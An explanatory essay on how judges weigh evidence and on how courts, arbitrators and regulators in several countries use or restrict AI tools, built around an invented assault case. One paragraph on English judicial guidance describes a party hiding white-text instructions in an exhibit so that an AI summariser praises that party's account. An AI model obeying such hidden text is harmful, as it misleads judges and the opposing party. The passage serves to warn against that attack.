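# AI tools and human judges in deciding what evidence means and how much its emotional force should count

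## What does a judge decide when weighing evidence?

Courts settle disputes by working out what happened and then applying the law. Whoever works out what happened is called the fact-finder. This is a jury in some trials, a judge sitting alone in others, and an arbitrator where the parties have agreed to stay out of court. Until recently, fact-finders did the reading, listening and thinking themselves, with some help from clerks. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and they can now process a case file in minutes and draft a presentable judgment. Somebody therefore has to decide which parts of the job a machine may take over. "Weighing the evidence" involves at least eight different activities, and treating them as one makes that decision hard to discuss.

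An invented assault case makes the judge's different decisions easier to tell apart. Prosecutors have charged Cole with assaulting Price, his former business partner, on the steps outside Price's flat. Cole admits he was there, but says that Price came at him, that he pushed Price away, and that Price fell down the steps. Price says that Cole punched him repeatedly. Two days before the incident, Cole had texted Price "you'll be sorry". A police officer photographed the bruises on Price's face and ribs. A neighbour saw part of the incident from her window. When the prosecutor asks her who moved first, she is silent for several seconds before she answers, "Cole, I think." Price's sister has written a victim impact statement, an account for the sentencing court of the harm the crime caused, in this case to the family. A judge hears the case without a jury.

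Between this file and a verdict somebody has to do the following.

1. Transcribe and sort. The neighbour's testimony becomes text, and the message and photographs get dates and labels.
2. Summarise. A summary leaves things out, and choosing what to leave out takes a view of what matters. "The neighbour testified that Cole moved first" is shorter than the transcript and has lost the words "I think".
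3. Fix what words mean. "You'll be sorry" could be a threat of violence. It could also come from a man who is about to sue, or who thinks his partner is making a bad mistake.
4. Draw inferences. Suppose it was a threat. How much does that tell anyone about who started a fight two days later?
5. Judge credibility. The neighbour may have paused because she is careful, because she is afraid of Cole, or because she did not really see. Lawyers call her manner, as distinct from her words, her demeanour.
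6. Decide how far emotional force should count. The photographs are unpleasant to look at and the sister's statement is worse.
7. Apply the legal test, which here means the definition of assault, the law of self-defence and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt.
8. Give reasons that Cole, Price and an appeal court can read.

An interpretive judgement is a decision about what words, conduct or events mean, as distinct from finding or copying them. Even transcription involves one, because the transcriber chooses whether to record the neighbour's silence. The steps also don't follow a fixed order. A judge who believes the neighbour will probably see the text message as more sinister, and seeing it that way makes the neighbour easier to believe.

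### Relevance, probative value and prejudice

Anglo-American law has terms for parts of this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* is a good guide to them. Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it tends to make a fact more or less probable than it would be without the evidence, and if that fact matters under the law that governs the case. Evidence is either relevant or not, but the standard is low, and Cole's message easily meets it.

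A judge has to look outside the law to decide whether evidence is relevant. James Bradley Thayer, the American scholar whose 1898 treatise shaped the subject, wrote that the law "furnishes no test of relevancy" and relies on logic and general experience instead. His successor John Henry Wigmore disagreed, arguing that courts have ruled on the same kinds of evidence so often that their rulings bind later judges. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Wigmore also wanted relevant evidence to have some "plus value" beyond the bare minimum, and that depends so heavily on the particular case that an old ruling can hardly settle it. Thayer's view seems stronger, since a judge deciding what a former business partner meant by "you'll be sorry" has no statute to apply.

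Probative value is the degree to which a piece of evidence makes a disputed fact more or less likely. Weight is how much the evidence counts in the decision once the judge has admitted it. Ideally the two match. The law on unfair prejudice exists because they can differ when evidence influences the fact-finder improperly, for example by provoking anger at a party. Rule 403 (Justia, *Rule 403*) lets a court exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice "substantially" outweighs its probative value. Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial merely because it damages one side's case. The textbook section *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* gives the example of a confession, which hurts the defendant badly but is proper evidence.

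The photographs of Price show where the bruises are, which bears on whether he fell or took punches, and they may also make the judge want to punish someone. Their emotional weight is the part of their influence that comes from the feelings they arouse, whether or not that influence is proper. Cole cannot keep them out by conceding that Price was hurt. The drafters' notes, which GovInfo (2011) reproduces, list photographs and murder weapons among the items courts admit as aids to understanding even where nobody disputes the point. The US Supreme Court dealt with a related problem, a defendant's offer to concede an earlier conviction, in *Old Chief v. United States*. The sister's statement has no bearing on who moved first, so it has no place in the verdict, but it is what the sentencing court wants to read.

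When a jury decides a case, the judge can keep the worst material from it. But Cole's judge has to look at a photograph to rule on it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubt about whether anyone can then put it out of their mind.

### Rules and standards

Evidence law contains both rules, which fix the result in advance as a speed limit does, and standards, such as "drive reasonably", which leave the result to judgement. The ban on hearsay is a rule with exceptions. In general, a court will not rely on a statement made outside court to prove what the statement asserts. Suppose the neighbour's husband told a friend that Price swung first, and then declined to testify. The judge must not treat the remark as proof that Price swung first, even if everybody agrees that the husband is honest. Lawyers call it formalism when a judge follows the stated rule even though the particular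 facts favour a different result.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defends such rules by their long-run results. If people are bad at telling reliable hearsay from unreliable hearsay, excluding nearly all of it may produce fewer mistakes than letting them try, even though it sometimes produces a silly outcome. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a guess about error rates, and critics reply that nobody has strong evidence for that guess.

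Rules once determined how much weight evidence carried. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, recalls that medieval courts in continental Europe required a set number of uncontradicted witnesses to prove a given kind of claim, and a set number of witnesses of one class or sex to cancel a single witness of higher rank. Modern law mostly has no such rules. A judge can look up whether hearsay is admissible, but not how much a witness's hesitation counts. "Reasonable doubt" and the balancing test in Rule 403 are standards rather than fixed rules.

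### Putting a number on weight

Probability theory offers one way to make weight exact. Let H be the claim that Cole punched Price repeatedly and E a new piece of evidence. Bayes's rule, in what mathematicians call its odds form, reads:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the odds.

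Suppose the judge has considered the message and the neighbour and puts the odds that Cole punched Price at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A doctor then testifies that bruising like that in the photographs appears in 60% of people who have taken repeated punches and in 3% of people who have fallen down steps. (The case and these figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, which is 20. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 20 gives 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of five sixths, about 83%.

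It would be a mistake to conclude from the 3% alone that Cole is 97% likely to have thrown the punches, because that probability also depends on the starting odds. If the odds had started at 1 to 100, the same bruises would have brought them only to 1 to 5, or about 17%. A California prosecutor made this mistake in *People v. Collins*, which Tribe discusses at length. He multiplied assumed frequencies for features such as a blond ponytail and a partly yellow car, got one in twelve million, and told the jury this was the chance that the accused couple were innocent. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Even if the figure were right, a population of twenty-four million couples would contain about two that matched, and the chance that a given matching couple was innocent would be nearer one in two.

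Theorists disagree about which number in the calculation is the probative value. Some use the likelihood ratio, which stays at 20 whatever else the judge has heard. Others use the change in probability, which depends on the rest of the evidence. The bruises raise the probability by 63 percentage points for Cole's judge, who started at 20%, but would raise it by less than five points for a judge who was already 95% sure.

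Finding the inputs is harder. Real cases seldom have figures like the doctor's percentages, and there are none for the neighbour's pause. When figures do exist, someone has to choose the comparison group, which could be everyone who falls down steps or only men of Price's age who fall after a shove. Different groups give different ratios, and the choice is open to argument.

### Tribe's objection

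Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor with a mathematics degree, was responding to a 1970 proposal by the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley that experts show jurors how to update their beliefs using Bayes's rule. In their example, a woman was killed with a knife that bore a palm print like her boyfriend's, of a type found in one person in a thousand. If a juror put the chance that he used the knife at one in four before considering the print, the juror should then raise it to 99.7%, by their calculation.

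Tribe noticed that they had reached 99.7% by making two assumptions. The first was that the boyfriend would certainly have left a print if he had done it, although killers wear gloves and wipe handles. The second was that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence, which leaves out the possibility that somebody framed him. Giving each of these omitted possibilities a probability of 10% lowers the figure from 99.7% to 75%. Tribe thought the two authors, though sophisticated, forgot framing because it is awkward to fit into the formula. He summed up the syndrome as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." He concluded that partial quantification may well produce more errors than no quantification.

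The same thing happens in Cole's case. With a one-in-ten chance that Price already had such bruises from something earlier in the day, the bruising is 64% likely if Cole punched him and just under 13% likely if he did not. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 20 to about 5, and the final probability from 83% to about 56%. Even a correct figure would concern only whether Cole threw punches. Whether he was defending himself is a separate question with no percentage attached, and Tribe expected jurors' attention to return to the number on the board.

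Combining several items is also difficult. In another of his examples, a robbery takes fifteen minutes, some time between 3:00 and 3:30. One witness sees the accused half a mile away at 3:10, and another sees him there at 3:20. Each sighting alone looks bad for him, but together they are an alibi. Anyone who multiplies the ratios as if the sightings were independent will wrongly count them as stronger evidence against him. Computing has since eased that difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes how researchers use Bayesian networks, diagrams of which facts depend on which, to handle large bodies of connected evidence. But someone still has to make up the numbers that the networks need for soft items.

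Some of Tribe's objections would stand even if every figure were right. A jury that convicts at a stated 95% probability of guilt tells the defendant that a one-in-twenty risk of convicting an innocent person is acceptable, and Tribe thought a court should not announce that. He also saw a trial as partly a ritual in which jurors apply the community's intuitions, and he feared that jurors given a formula would come to see their role as mechanical.

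His evidence that numbers crowd out other considerations is thin. He gave one worked example and cited no experiment on jurors. He also conceded that mathematics had exposed the error in the palm-print case, and he was willing to let defendants use figures to raise a doubt. In a footnote he allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time might learn not to give too much weight to what can be counted. He was sure that a jury is not such a body, but he did not consider whether a judge with a computer might do better.

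### Comparing whole stories

Most fact-finders appear to reason about the evidence as a whole rather than item by item. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), the psychologists Pennington and Hastie proposed that people facing a mass of evidence build a causal summary of it. For jurors this is a story about what happened, and they choose the verdict that fits it best. When the two later made a story easier or harder for mock jurors to construct from the evidence, verdicts changed, although participants remembered the evidence equally well. People who gave one judgement at the end of the case behaved as the story model predicts, while those asked for a rating after each block of evidence adjusted a running score up or down. So the way someone presents a file, and when they ask for an opinion, can change how the fact-finder reasons.

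The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo have a similar account of legal proof, which they call relative plausibility. *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (Pardo, 2025) describes how the parties offer competing explanations and the fact-finder compares them, or constructs another. The better explanation wins an ordinary American civil case, but the defence can win a criminal case with the worse one if it is plausible enough to raise a reasonable doubt. Cole's judge would ask how well each man's account fits the bruises, the neighbour's view from the window and what people generally know about fights, and whether any evidence that should exist if the account were true is missing. The judge can answer these questions without a likelihood ratio for the text message.

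The account also handles a case that embarrasses the formula. Cole drove to Price's street that evening. The prosecution says that he went to attack Price, and Cole says that he went to collect some papers. The drive is equally likely on both accounts, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and strictly speaking it is irrelevant, yet any court would hear about it, because both explanations need it. (Defenders of probability answer that courts admit some evidence just to make the rest intelligible.)

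Scholars disagree about how well Allen and Pardo have established their theory. In *Clarifying relative plausibility*, Allen and Pardo claim that evidence scholarship is shifting towards explanation and that theirs is the best version available. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, tends to agree with the conclusion but objects that they present no data or testable hypotheses and cannot rely on the support for the story model. Hastie (2019), who helped to create the story model, calls the theory "promising, but insufficient" in the title of his paper, *The case for relative plausibility theory*. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, accepts it as a description of what fact-finders do and denies that it conflicts with Bayesian reasoning. Gelbach's position is attractive because asking which story better explains the bruises is not far from asking on which story the bruises are more probable.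 The remaining disagreement is largely about whether anyone should express the answer as a number.

### What a language model does with a case file

Software first splits the file's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts photographs into strings of numbers if the model accepts images. If the file is too long to process at once, a search program usually picks out the passages that look relevant. The model uses this input and billions of numerical settings fixed during training to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary or draft is complete. These probabilities are about which token comes next, not whether Cole is guilty, and a model that writes "the likelihood ratio is about 20" has generated that figure in the same way as the rest of the sentence. Many current models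 generate pages of intermediate working before they answer, which often improves the answer, but the working consists of tokens as well. The procedure also does not keep the eight steps apart unless somebody asks for them one at a time. A short summary may include the sentence "Two days before the assault, Cole threatened Price", which looks like routine summarizing but fixes the meaning of the message and assumes that there was an assault. A judge who starts from that sentence may never learn that there was a choice to make. Cases like this are part of why people who write about automated decisions ask for "meaningful human control" and not just a signature.

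## What do courts now let AI tools do with evidence?

Most American federal judges may have tried an AI tool at work, but few use one regularly. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal judges, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026).

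Nearly four in five judges did not reply, which is a bigger problem for the 60% figure than the sample size. The share among all 502 would be about 14% if none of the judges who did not reply had ever used an AI tool, and about 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI were probably more willing to answer, so 60% may have been somewhat high at the time. However, LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) dates the survey to late 2025, and use may well have grown since.

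Judges use AI tools more for law than for evidence. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* reports that 30% of the judges surveyed use AI for legal research and 15.5% use it to review documents. Cole's judge might use AI to search two years of messages for the word "sorry", to summarize them, or to assess whether "you'll be sorry" was a threat, and could reasonably report all three as document review. Policies vary widely between chambers. In the same survey, a third of the judges permit their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibit it and 17.6% discourage it. More than 45% said their court administration had offered no training.

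Judges are also trying the tools on tasks that affect the evidence less directly. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) lists jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask during hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used a tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Suggested questions can change what evidence the judge has to weigh. If a model suggests asking the neighbour how good her eyesight is, and nobody thinks to ask whether she has spoken to Price since the incident, the judge may never learn whether she has.

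### China, Brazil and Argentina

Some courts have built their own systems. In June 2024 the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, in southern China, introduced a language model that assists with 85 procedures, from filing a case to drafting the judgment. *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) reports that the judge there makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the reasoning. In Cole's case, the judge would first decide, for example, that self-defence fails, and the model would then draft the reasons.

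The Shenzhen procedure leaves the verdict to a person but removes a useful check. Judges sometimes change their minds when they cannot write a convincing justification for the result they had in mind, but a model can write a fluent justification for either result. Liu and Li worry that the procedure reinforces whatever the judge already believed, although their own experiment with judges produced mixed evidence. The procedure complies, at least formally, with a December 2022 policy document in which China's Supreme People's Court said that AI may assist judges but must not replace them in deciding cases.

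In December 2024, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced MARIA, a tool that drafts reports on appeals, first analyses of some complaints, and the short summaries that appear at the top of judgments. Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025, and it binds the courts that the Council supervises. The resolution classifies tools that assess evidence as high-risk, and tools that draft supporting text as low-risk if the judge supervises them and settles the final version. A tool that drafts a report on an appeal can easily do both, since the report has to describe what the witnesses said.

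In October 2025, an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge had left in the ruling a chatbot's offer of a rewritten section, ready to copy and paste. The appeal court could not tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own, and ordered a new trial.

### Judgments that relied on things that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and citations, and judges have failed to catch some of them. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American trial courts that long predates AI. The appeals court suspected that the lawyer had used a chatbot and fined her $2,500.

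A federal case from Mississippi is more worrying where evidence is concerned. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate issued an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes in education. The order named people who were not parties to the case and relied on witness declarations that were not in the file. He replaced it after the state's lawyers objected. In a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the original order, and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

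These mistakes came to light because lawyers could check the order against a database of cases or their own file. A summary that turns the neighbour's "Cole, I think" into "the neighbour identified Cole as the aggressor" contains no false citation. Cole's lawyer would spot the change if the judgment repeated it, but if the judge only read the summary and believed the neighbour a little more, nobody would have anything to check. So the number of invented cases lawyers have caught is a poor guide to how often AI tools have misled judges about evidence.

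### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a private non-profit that runs arbitrations for businesses and individuals, has gone further than most courts. On 3 November 2025 it opened an AI arbitrator to construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to its launch notice, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both parties have to opt in. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

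In an invented example, a builder claims $18,000 for extra drainage work. The owner had emailed, "Go ahead, we'll sort it out at the end." The builder thinks this was a promise to pay, and the owner thinks it postponed the question.

1. Each side uploads its argument, documents and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The system produces a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues. The parties comment on these for the human arbitrator.
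3. The human arbitrator reviews the summaries and comments, and edits or confirms the issues.
4. The system analyses each issue, including what the email meant, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The system drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and who pays the costs.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it.

The owner can object at the second step if the summary says that she "agreed to pay". She cannot object to the analysis of her email, because the parties see the final award but never the issue analyses or the draft award, according to the FAQ in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*.

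The American Arbitration Association says in its answers to common questions that its AI tool does not make case decisions on its own. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), both parties consent to have the system "make a preliminary decision in the case", which the human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. The two descriptions are compatible, since nothing takes effect until a person signs. But "preliminary decision" is the better description, because the system's document already names a winner, an amount and the reasons.

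The system picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, although a party can object to the choice for reasons such as bias. The award is due within five business days after the parties' feedback stage ends. The parties can then ask for corrections of clerical, typographical and calculation errors, but not for the claims to be reconsidered. They also agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in any later lawsuit. The arbitrator must act diligently, but no rule expressly requires the arbitrator to open the exhibits. An owner who suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it would find this very hard to prove.

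The association reports cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% sooner. These are its own early figures, and they do not measure how often arbitrators change the result in the draft. A sceptical party would probably want to know that before opting in.

It is unclear how large a claim the service can handle. Before the launch, Mondaq's *AI as arbitrator for certain low value construction disputes at AAA-ICDR* described it as "potentially limited" to cases of $25,000 or less, and the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* describes it as available only for low-value cases. The association's rules set no limit, but they set a filing cost of $2,500, a tenth of a $25,000 claim, which would deter many people with smaller claims.

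The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases. Excluding live witnesses means that demeanour plays no part, and evidence such as photographs of drains is unlikely to provoke strong emotion. Credibility can still be in dispute, however. If a builder and an owner submit contradictory written accounts of a phone call, someone has to decide whom to believe, and the system will produce the first draft of that decision.

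### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding regulation adopted in 2024, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and attaches duties to them. The list in Annex III includes systems that assist a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law and in applying ..." to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar tools in arbitration and other dispute resolution. In Cole's case, the list covers tools that help a judge decide what the text message means, what can be inferred from it, and how the law of self-defence applies.

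The EU AI Act allows AI tools to assist judges, but Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory text, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Article 14 is enforceable, and it requires makers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person should be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and "disregard, override or reverse" the output. Separate provisions cover software that claims to recognise emotions.

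These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

It is unclear how much of a judge's everyday use of AI the Act will cover. Recital 61 excludes purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. Article 6 also exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a narrow procedural task or a task preparatory to the real assessment. The maker of a summarising tool will presumably argue that a summary is preparatory. That seems right for a list of dates but wrong for a summary containing the words "Cole threatened Price", which already interprets the message. The Act's high-risk category also depends on what a system's maker intends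 it for, so it is unclear how far it covers a judge who pastes a witness statement into an ordinary chatbot.

### Guidance for judges in England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales have guidance that covers that situation. EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces the version dated 31 October 2025, which applies to judges and their staff. The guidance is advice from the judiciary's leadership, not legislation, although parts of it use the word "must".

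The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, if the judge takes care that the summary is accurate. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently. Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. They must always read the underlying documents, because AI tools "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". They must not put confidential material into a public chatbot, which rules out most of an unpublished case file. They generally do not have to tell the parties that they used AI in preparing a judgment.

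The advice against legal analysis is based on the claim that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That claim describes the tools available in 2025, and it gives a judge no reason to avoid using them for analysis once they improve. The duty to read the documents would apply even if the summaries were excellent, and it is the more useful protection for Cole. But it also removes much of the time saving, since a judge who has to read everything anyway mainly gains help finding things in the documents. The guidance does not specify whether to read the summary before or after the documents, although the order probably affects how the judge reads them.

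The guidance includes a warning about "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. A party could use it to hide an instruction in an exhibit telling any AI tool to describe that party's account as consistent and well supported. A judge who relied on the tool's summary would then get the party's own assessment of its account. Reading the exhibit wouldn't reveal the instruction, but it would let the judge compare the visible text with the summary.

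### Rules that keep AI out of findings and testimony

India's courts have produced some of the bluntest rules. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a southern state, adopted a policy that forbids its district courts from using AI tools to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments. Judges and staff who break it risk disciplinary action. The policy permits approved tools for limited purposes under human supervision. The ban on findings is hard to apply, because if a judge adopts an AI summary that describes a witness as certain, the tool has contributed to a finding even though the judge asked only for a summary.

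In December 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines on AI for courts and tribunals. They set out 15 principles, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. A court without any policy could start from them, but a judge reading a particular AI-generated summary will need more specific guidance.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, also restricts how witnesses and lawyers use AI. Under its Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, generative AI "must not be used in generating the content of affidavits, witness statements" and similar material. An affidavit, a sworn written statement, must include a declaration that nobody used AI to generate it. The court's reason is that such documents should contain what witnesses know, in their own words.

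Price might tell his lawyer, "He hit me, I don't know, two or three times, then I was on the ground." A chatbot asked to tidy this up could return "Cole punched me repeatedly, causing me to fall," and Price might sign it in good faith. The judge would then read a statement that omits Price's uncertainty about the number of blows and adds a claim about what caused his fall, which the parties dispute. Lawyers have long polished witness statements in this way, and a ban aimed at software doesn't stop them. But a lawyer has professional duties and can be asked about the changes, and most witnesses can't reach a lawyer as easily as a chatbot.

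Separate guidelines for New South Wales judges are stricter than the English ones. Under the New South Wales guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to assess or analyse evidence before giving judgment, or to formulate their reasons. Courts in both jurisdictions accept software that only transcribes.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American rulemakers have focused on AI output that a party offers as evidence. Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap in the rules (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires proof that the tool is reliable. But no rule squarely prevents a police officer or a victim from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

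The officer in Cole's case might upload the photographs of the bruises and tell the court that a program attributed them to punches. A doctor who offered that opinion would have to defend the method, but the officer would not, having only run the program. A judge could probably exclude the remark under Rule 403, because a conclusion that nobody in court can explain has little probative value and may greatly impress a jury. The gap is therefore narrower than Bellin's example suggests, but exclusion is left to each judge's discretion.

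The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. In the committee's latest draft, a party offering AI output without an expert, where a human giving the same opinion would have to be one, must show four things:

- the evidence will help the fact-finder
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
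- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it applies them reliably to the case

The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, and would have to notify the other side in advance. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show how the system's makers trained it and that the system is rarely wrong.

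The committee doubted that the hearsay rule could do this job, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin disagrees, judging by his title, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*. One advantage of his approach is that judges already apply the hearsay rule every day. The draft rule would instead turn every dispute about a program into a costly dispute about its reliability. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that some commentators feared for parties who cannot afford technical experts.

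Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. After mixed public comments, the committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to recommend action for the time being. Some commentators thought there was no problem yet to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors are already offering AI output without experts. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that when the committee put its revised draft to technology specialists in Boston on 15 October, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software. By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Even if the committee revives the rule, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more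 than three years.

The draft rule would also not cover judges' own use of AI. If the prosecutor wanted to show the court a program's analysis of the bruises, Cole would get notice and a chance to challenge it. The rule would provide neither if the judge ran the same photographs through the program in chambers, and Cole might never find out. The committee's concern that nobody can cross-examine a program applies at least as strongly in that case.

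### Which rules bind, and what they leave open

| Rule | Force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 | Whether summaries count as preparatory; judges' use of general chatbots |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance, England and Wales | Advice to judges and their staff | Inference, credibility and emotional force, beyond the duty to read the documents |
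| Kerala High Court policy | Binding on district courts in the state | When a summary amounts to a finding |
| UNESCO guidelines | Advice | Individual tasks, since they set general principles |
| New South Wales practice note | Binding on parties and lawyers in the Supreme Court | Statements that a human lawyer has polished |
| New South Wales guidelines for judges | Advice | What a transcript should record besides words |
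| American Arbitration Association rules | Binding by agreement on parties who opt in | Whether the arbitrator must open the exhibits |
| Draft Rule 707 | None | The judge's own use of AI |

Most of these texts are strict about the end of the judge's task, when there is an order to sign, and relaxed about the beginning. They barely mention transcription, although it involves choices. They sensibly warn that summaries may be inaccurate, but an accurate summary can also cause problems. Suppose Price's sister writes four pages for the sentencing court about what the family has been through, and a tool reduces them to "the victim's sister reports continuing distress". The summary is accurate, but it removes nearly all of the statement's emotional weight. Whether that helps or harms the sentencing depends on how much the feeling ought to count, and the English guidance doesn't help a judge decide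 that.

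## Can AI tools say what documents and testimony mean?

When a court reads an insurance policy, it usually wants to know how ordinary people would understand the words. AI tools have a better claim to help with that than with what Cole meant by his text message, because they were trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing. At least one American judge has tried using them to find the ordinary meaning of words.

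### The trampoline case

James Snell, a contractor, installed an in-ground trampoline. He dug a pit, built a retaining wall and added a decorative wooden cap. When he was sued over a child's injury, he asked his insurer to cover the lawsuit. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) without deciding what landscaping means. Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not build recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

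Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, about the hours he had spent trying to define "landscaping." He found no single test in the dictionaries. A definition that required plants or other natural things would exclude walkways and accent lights. If the purpose had to be aesthetic, regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement wouldn't count, though Newsom had considered it landscaping when he regraded his own. Photographs of Snell's project didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why, and he distrusted the reaction.

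A clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer described altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, with examples that included paths, fences and water features. The clerk then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT's answer was that it can be. Google Bard's answer to the same question gave a broad definition that included the trampoline and a narrow one that excluded it, and added that there was no right or wrong answer.

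Newsom concluded from the two chatbots' answers that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". That is a fair reading of ChatGPT's answer but a generous one of Bard's. Bard's answer was arguably better, since the dictionaries also support both a broad and a narrow use. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model assumes both that one correct answer exists and that the model can supply it. It says critics have mostly attacked the second assumption. The first matters in practice because American courts commonly resolve a real ambiguity in a policy against the insurer, which wrote it, so a confident answer about an ambiguous word could change who wins.

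### Why a chatbot might know

Newsom's main argument is that language models can help courts find ordinary meaning because they learn from a vast record of how people talk. He cites 400 to 500 billion words for one early model, from sources ranging from novels to comment threads. He adds that models use context, so they can tell a baseball bat from the animal. Surveys are too slow and expensive for most cases, while his queries cost nothing. A judge who publishes the questions and answers also shows more of the reasoning than one who picks a definition from several dictionaries without explaining the choice.

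The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had made a similar case in *Generative Interpretation* (2023), which Newsom cites. They emphasise the weakness of the usual alternative, a judge's own sense of the language. People tend to overestimate how many others read a text as they do, which psychologists call false consensus bias, and a judge who relies on introspection may be hard to dissuade. One of their examples is a burglary policy that required visible marks made by tools. The burglar at a fertiliser plant left tyre marks but no tool marks, and the insurer refused to pay, although the requirement was meant to exclude inside jobs. A judge who finds the insurer's reading obvious may wrongly assume that the plant's owner would have found it obvious too.

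Newsom admits that people who write little online contribute little to the training data. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it described only a sled, although in the American South, where his court sits, the word can also mean a knitted cap. He also admits that courts want the meaning a word had when the parties signed a contract or the legislature passed a law, and a chatbot's answer may mix decades of usage.

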